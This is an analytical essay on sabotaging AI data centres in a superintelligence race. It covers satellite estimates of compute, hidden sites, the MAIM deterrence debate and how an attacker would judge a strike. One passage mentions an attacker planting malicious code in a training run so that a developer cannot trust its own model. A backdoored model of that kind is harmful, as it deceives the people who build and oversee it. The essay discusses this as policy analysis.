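Public discussion often relies instead on figures like those in *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), by Edouard and Jeremie Harris of Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government. They warned that American data centres were highly exposed to sabotage. According to Perrigo's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, they wrote that fairly cheap attacks could disable leading AI data centres for "months". They estimated that one kind of attack could shut a large site for six months to a year.

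The Harrises spent a year on the investigation and visited a data centre with former special forces soldiers. They consulted people including former cyber operatives and executives who design and build data centres. Such people are well placed to judge how long it takes to replace a broken part. The Harrises also expect that China, which makes many of the components, would delay repairs by holding back replacements if it thought the United States was close to superintelligence. The published version of the report leaves out details that outsiders would need to check the figure.

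Their estimate covers the outage at one site, and converting it into a national delay requires the same assumptions as the models. Suppose the site has 5% of the country's compute, the total triples every year, and everything else continues as before. While the site is shut, the national total runs about two and a half weeks behind schedule, even if the outage lasts a year. The delay to a particular project could be much longer if its main training run was at that site, or close to zero if it used other sites.

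Delaney's six-month threshold is likewise a judgement, and it is not independent of the 2026 model, because Delaney advised the researcher who built it. The model's main advantage over such judgements is that other people can change its assumptions and see how the result changes. Experience supports its delays of one to five years no better than Gladstone's "months". The two figures are compatible, since the model's is for the delay to a country's progress towards superintelligence and Gladstone's is for how long a building would be out of operation.

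## Could an attacker tell whether a strike on AI compute had worked?

Models of the delay assume a loss of chips, but a real attacker would have to estimate that loss from a distance, then judge what the rival's AI project could still do. Physical damage would usually be the easiest part to assess. The largest AI data centres stand above ground, and Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* describes data centres as costly to conceal. A satellite image taken on the next clear day would show a collapsed roof or a row of burned cooling units.

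### Measuring a data centre from outside

An attacker has to know how much compute a site held before a strike to say how much the strike disabled. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how civilian researchers estimate a site's compute for a public database. They learn of sites from news reports and company announcements, then look for them in satellite images. A modern AI data centre can resemble a warehouse or factory, but usually has cooling units with fans, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation outside. Free, low-resolution images show when builders clear the land and put up roofs. Counting the fans takes sharper images, with 30 cm or less per pixel.

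Almost all the electricity that computers use turns into heat, so the cooling equipment indicates how much computing a site can support:

IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

IT power is the electricity that the computers and their networking use, and the overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting. At a Google data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, the researchers counted seven cooling towers and calculated a capacity of 210.5 MW, which almost exactly matched the figure in a permit document. They estimate the number of chips from the power and the types of chip the owner has probably been buying.

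Permits and company statements provide a check. American data centres normally need air-quality permits for their diesel generators, and the applications may show the number of buildings and the planned power supply. For the OpenAI and Oracle site at Abilene, Texas, six sources gave figures between 139 and 190 MW per building, and the researchers settled on 147 MW.

Epoch AI thinks about 80% of its estimates of IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. If it puts a site at 500 MW, the site probably uses between about 360 and 700 MW. In comparisons with other evidence, the cooling model's predictions fell between 77% and 118% of the reference value. But the researchers had adjusted the model using the same reference data, so it might be less accurate on new sites.

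Misidentifying the equipment can cause a larger error. The researchers mistook one type of cooling equipment for another at Microsoft's Fairwater data centre in Wisconsin, so they first estimated it at 1.5 GW, which is unrealistic for a building of its size. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside, but they can hold tens of thousands of AI chips.

The database is also incomplete. On 3 December 2026 it covered an estimated 46% of the world's AI compute, with a 90% range of 30 to 79%. Suppose an attacker had an equally complete list of a rival's sites and destroyed 90% of the compute on it. The attacker would have destroyed between 27% and 71% of the rival's total. If that total normally triples every year and growth restarts from what survives, the set-back would be between about three and fourteen months, even if the attacker assessed the damage at every listed site correctly.

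An intelligence agency should do better than this, since it has spies and its own satellites. But some of the public evidence might disappear when an attacker most needed it. A government at war could stop publishing permits, and companies that now advertise their new data centres would have reason to keep quiet about replacements.

### Surviving chips and relocated work

Chips may still work inside a ruined building, and a strike that destroys a substation may leave the building it supplies intact but useless. Yandex said that its three supercomputers had survived the Ukrainian attacks and that it was moving them elsewhere. An analyst could not have learned this from photographs of the damaged buildings alone.

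Heat can help show whether a site is running. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests looking for buildings that stay within a narrow temperature range all day, because their chips and cooling run constantly. But even if a bombed data centre stays cold, its chips may be running in another building a month later.

Outsiders would struggle to recognise that other building. The same paper warns that satellites are unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from ordinary ones. Epoch AI adds that even a perfect analysis of a site may not reveal who uses it, because AI companies often rent compute under secret agreements. An attacker might see a cloud company's data centre running at full power and not know whether it was training the rival's next model or doing unrelated work.

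*AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) compares data centres that serve military AI with the airfields and missile silos on Cold War target lists. The comparison works for locating the sites but less well for judging the effect of losing them, because a data centre's owner can switch its chips to different work within hours.

Cyberattacks would be harder still to assess. MIRI points out that developers watch a model's performance closely during training, so they could notice interference and restart from an earlier saved copy. The attacker would need continued access to the developer's systems to find out whether this had happened. Delaney describes a case in which the developer might not know the damage either, because an attacker has planted malicious code in a training run, or merely claimed to, and the developer is unsure whether to trust its own model.

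### What the project can still do

The effect on the AI project is the hardest part to judge, because copies of the model weights can survive and the staff still know the algorithms. According to MIRI, even the developers have been unable to predict how good their next model will be at a task such as finding software vulnerabilities. They can also improve a model after its main training by training it further or giving it better tools. An attacker could therefore estimate the loss of chips correctly and still misjudge how far the project had got.

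Jason Ross Arnold similarly argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that chips, compute and data centres may be poor guides to progress, because new algorithms and better use of data can matter as much. His main example is the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025. DeepSeek had developed R1 for much less than American companies were spending on their leading models.

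The DeepSeek example shows that a rival can misjudge progress even in peacetime, but DeepSeek revealed its own progress by releasing the model. A developer that feared another attack could keep its best model secret, and outsiders would then be unable to test it themselves.

### Nuclear programmes and AI projects compared

| Feature | Nuclear programme | Frontier AI project | Easier to assess |
|---|---|---|---|
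| Scarce material | Uranium, which inspectors can weigh | AI chips, which are countable but have no international inspectorate | Nuclear |
| Stored work | Enriched uranium, which nobody can duplicate | Model weights, which can exist in many copies | Nuclear |
| Main plants | Sometimes small or deep underground | Large, hot and above ground | AI |
| Inspectors | The IAEA, if the state allows access | None | Nuclear |
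| Public records | Few | Permits, company statements and customers' reports | AI, at least in peacetime |
| End point | A first bomb, sometimes revealed by a test | No agreed threshold | Nuclear |

Damage to AI compute is easiest to assess when a project depends on a few very large sites, and the largest sites are growing fast. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the computing capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since 2024. But some important sites are much smaller, such as Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, which has about 7% of the capacity of the largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. If a country spread its compute over sites of Horinger's size, an attacker would have to assess far more of them.

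Inspectors could remove some of the difficulty of assessing strikes on AI sites. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes checks modelled on the IAEA's. Inspectors would compare a data centre with its design to make sure it has no hidden rooms full of chips, and cameras could show whether anyone had moved or tampered with the chips. These measures would give an attacker a much better account of what a site held before a strike. They might not help afterwards, because the country attacked could keep inspectors out, as Iran has done at the sites bombed in June 2025.

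The lack of a clear end point is harder to remedy. Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, warns in its report *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) that the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) may be "neither discrete nor observable". AGI means AI that matches people at a wide variety of tasks. Stokes recommends that the United States find a technically sophisticated way to track the inputs to AGI and the performance of leading systems against key thresholds. He also wants officials to hold an exercise on when and how they might intervene to stop China from developing AGI.

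After a strike, counting inputs such as chips would help an attacker work out how much compute the rival had lost, and performance tests would show whether the rival's models were still improving. But to get test results, the attacker would need a public release of the models, a spy or the rival's cooperation.

Stokes also doubts that AGI guides China's AI community as it does Silicon Valley's. If he is right, an American estimate of how far a strike had delayed Chinese AGI could describe a delay to a project that China was not pursuing with much urgency. Estimates for Iran's nuclear programme have the same problem, because nobody has shown that its leaders had decided to build a bomb.

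### Finding undeclared data centres

An attacker also has to consider compute that was never on its target list. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to enforce agreements on AI, concludes that finding hidden sites becomes intractable as they get smaller. It cites a 2023 estimate, made with 70% confidence, that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 MW. Even that wide range covers only places that someone had already labelled as data centres.

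A state would need 100 sites, each with 10 MW of IT power, to hide a one-gigawatt cluster by splitting it up. Each site could run about 5,700 chips that draw 1,000 watts each. This follows from Epoch AI's rule of thumb for many servers, by which such a chip needs about 1,740 watts of IT power because the rest of the server and the network also use electricity. The state could more easily hide a few sites, which might be enough to run a finished model or continue research. Epoch AI acknowledges that the sites under 100 MW that it misses could add up to a significant amount of compute.

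Cooling equipment is the main feature that identifies a data centre, so concealing one mostly means hiding its heat. Researchers have suggested using the geophysical sensors that already detect tunnelling to look for underground sites. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) considers whether heat, sound or images could reveal chips on the seabed. According to the paper, nobody had seriously investigated this, and it was unclear whether anyone could build underwater sites large enough to train a leading model.

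Other evidence does not depend on heat. Suppliers of specialised equipment may know where they delivered it, and construction workers may post photographs online. *How to Catch a GPU* notes that combining independent methods raises the chance of detection. Suppose three methods each have a 50% chance of finding a given hidden site. If they are independent, the chance that at least one finds it is

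1 − 0.5³ = 87.5%

If all three methods rely on signs of cooling, a site that hides its heat may evade all of them. Using more methods also produces more false alarms. If each one wrongly flags 1% of 10,000 ordinary industrial buildings, the three together will produce about 300 false suspects, and an attacker without inspectors will struggle to rule them out.

A strict agreement on chip sales would reduce the work of finding hidden chips. If officials could account for every new chip, they would need to search only once, when the agreement began. An attacker without such an agreement would have to keep searching, because new chips could reach hidden sites after the strike.

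### The dispute over MAIM

MAIM requires states to see a rival's progress before they attack. Most of the published dispute is about judging that progress, but an attacker would need much the same information to tell whether the attack had worked.

Dan Hendrycks, who co-wrote the MAIM proposal, has suggested fully automated AI research as a red line, the point at which a rival would attack. MIRI objects that developers are approaching it gradually, so no single step would clearly justify an attack. Under the MAIM proposal, the threat of sabotage would also give states the leverage to demand inspections. MIRI argues that this is circular, because a state cannot credibly threaten to punish a violation that it needs inspections to detect. MIRI would prefer earlier limits that outsiders can monitor more easily, such as limits on making advanced chips or concentrating them in data centres.

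Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) warn in a RAND commentary, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, that poor intelligence could lead a state to attack too early. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, Wildeford and Delaney argue that hidden data centres or training spread over several places could conceal a project, and that a rival might misjudge the threat from an AI system even if it was developed publicly. They also say that the United States could deliberately make its progress hard to read, so that an enemy would not know where to strike.

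Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that poor visibility is a danger in any race to superintelligence, and that MAIM's proposals for inspections and communication would reduce it. They say the largest data centres are too big and hot to bury easily, and that security at most AI companies is so lax that capable states can already see inside. They also expect automated research to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would give rivals time to notice.

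The argument about size and heat is convincing for physical damage but does little to show what a project can still do after losing its main site. The point about lax security is more useful, because a spy inside the company could report whether training had resumed and how well the model performed. But a company that had just been attacked would probably tighten its security.

Barnett and Scher (2025) write in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that security has to fall within a narrow range, strong enough to keep models from terrorists and other non-state groups but weak enough for rival states to watch and sabotage the project. They think visibility is probably high today, because training a leading model takes many thousands of advanced chips, but warn that this could change.

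Hendrycks and Khoja are right that the critics' objections also apply to races without MAIM, so MAIM does not create the problem. But an attacker would still have to judge the result of its strike from the same poor evidence.

### Striking again or stopping too soon

Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that it has stopped a rival's project, and the developer then publishes nothing for six months. A crippled developer would stay silent with a probability of, say, 95%, and one that was secretly carrying on with a probability of 80%. The chance that the strike stopped the project is now

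(0.5 × 0.95) ÷ (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.80) = 54%

The attacker has learned almost nothing from six months of silence. If it fears for its survival, it may consider the remaining 46% chance high enough to justify another strike.

Signs of recovery could also provoke another strike. A country that has lost data centres needs new chips, buildings and power whether it is restoring its banks and hospitals or restarting an AI project. In Arnold's peacetime example, the United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud service and mistakes this for a surge towards superintelligence. An attacker might make this mistake more readily after a strike, because it would expect the rival to try again. A cloud company that announced a quick recovery to reassure its customers could make the mistake more likely, even if it had restored their services by taking chips away from AI training.

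Each further strike would probably fall on less certain targets, because the attacker would have hit the obvious ones first. It would also risk retaliation again. In the tabletop exercises that MIRI's author had seen, players representing the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects in secret. The attacks slowed both projects but never halted AI development. Such games reflect the assumptions of their designers and players, but they show how sabotage could become routine without being decisive.

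An attacker is most likely to be falsely confident when the visible damage is spectacular. Suppose a strike wrecks a rival's largest data centre, and the developer resumes training from a saved copy on chips rented under another company's name. The attacker sees ruins that nobody is repairing and concludes it has gained two years. It may then put off negotiations, or slow its own AI work to make it safer, even though the rival is only a few months behind its original schedule.

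Demanding stronger evidence before striking again would prevent some needless attacks but give a surviving project more time. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose making America's AI industry more resilient to deter such conflict. That could discourage a first strike by reducing what an attacker expects to gain. If an attacker struck anyway, spare capacity at many sites would make it harder for them to tell how much the strike had achieved.
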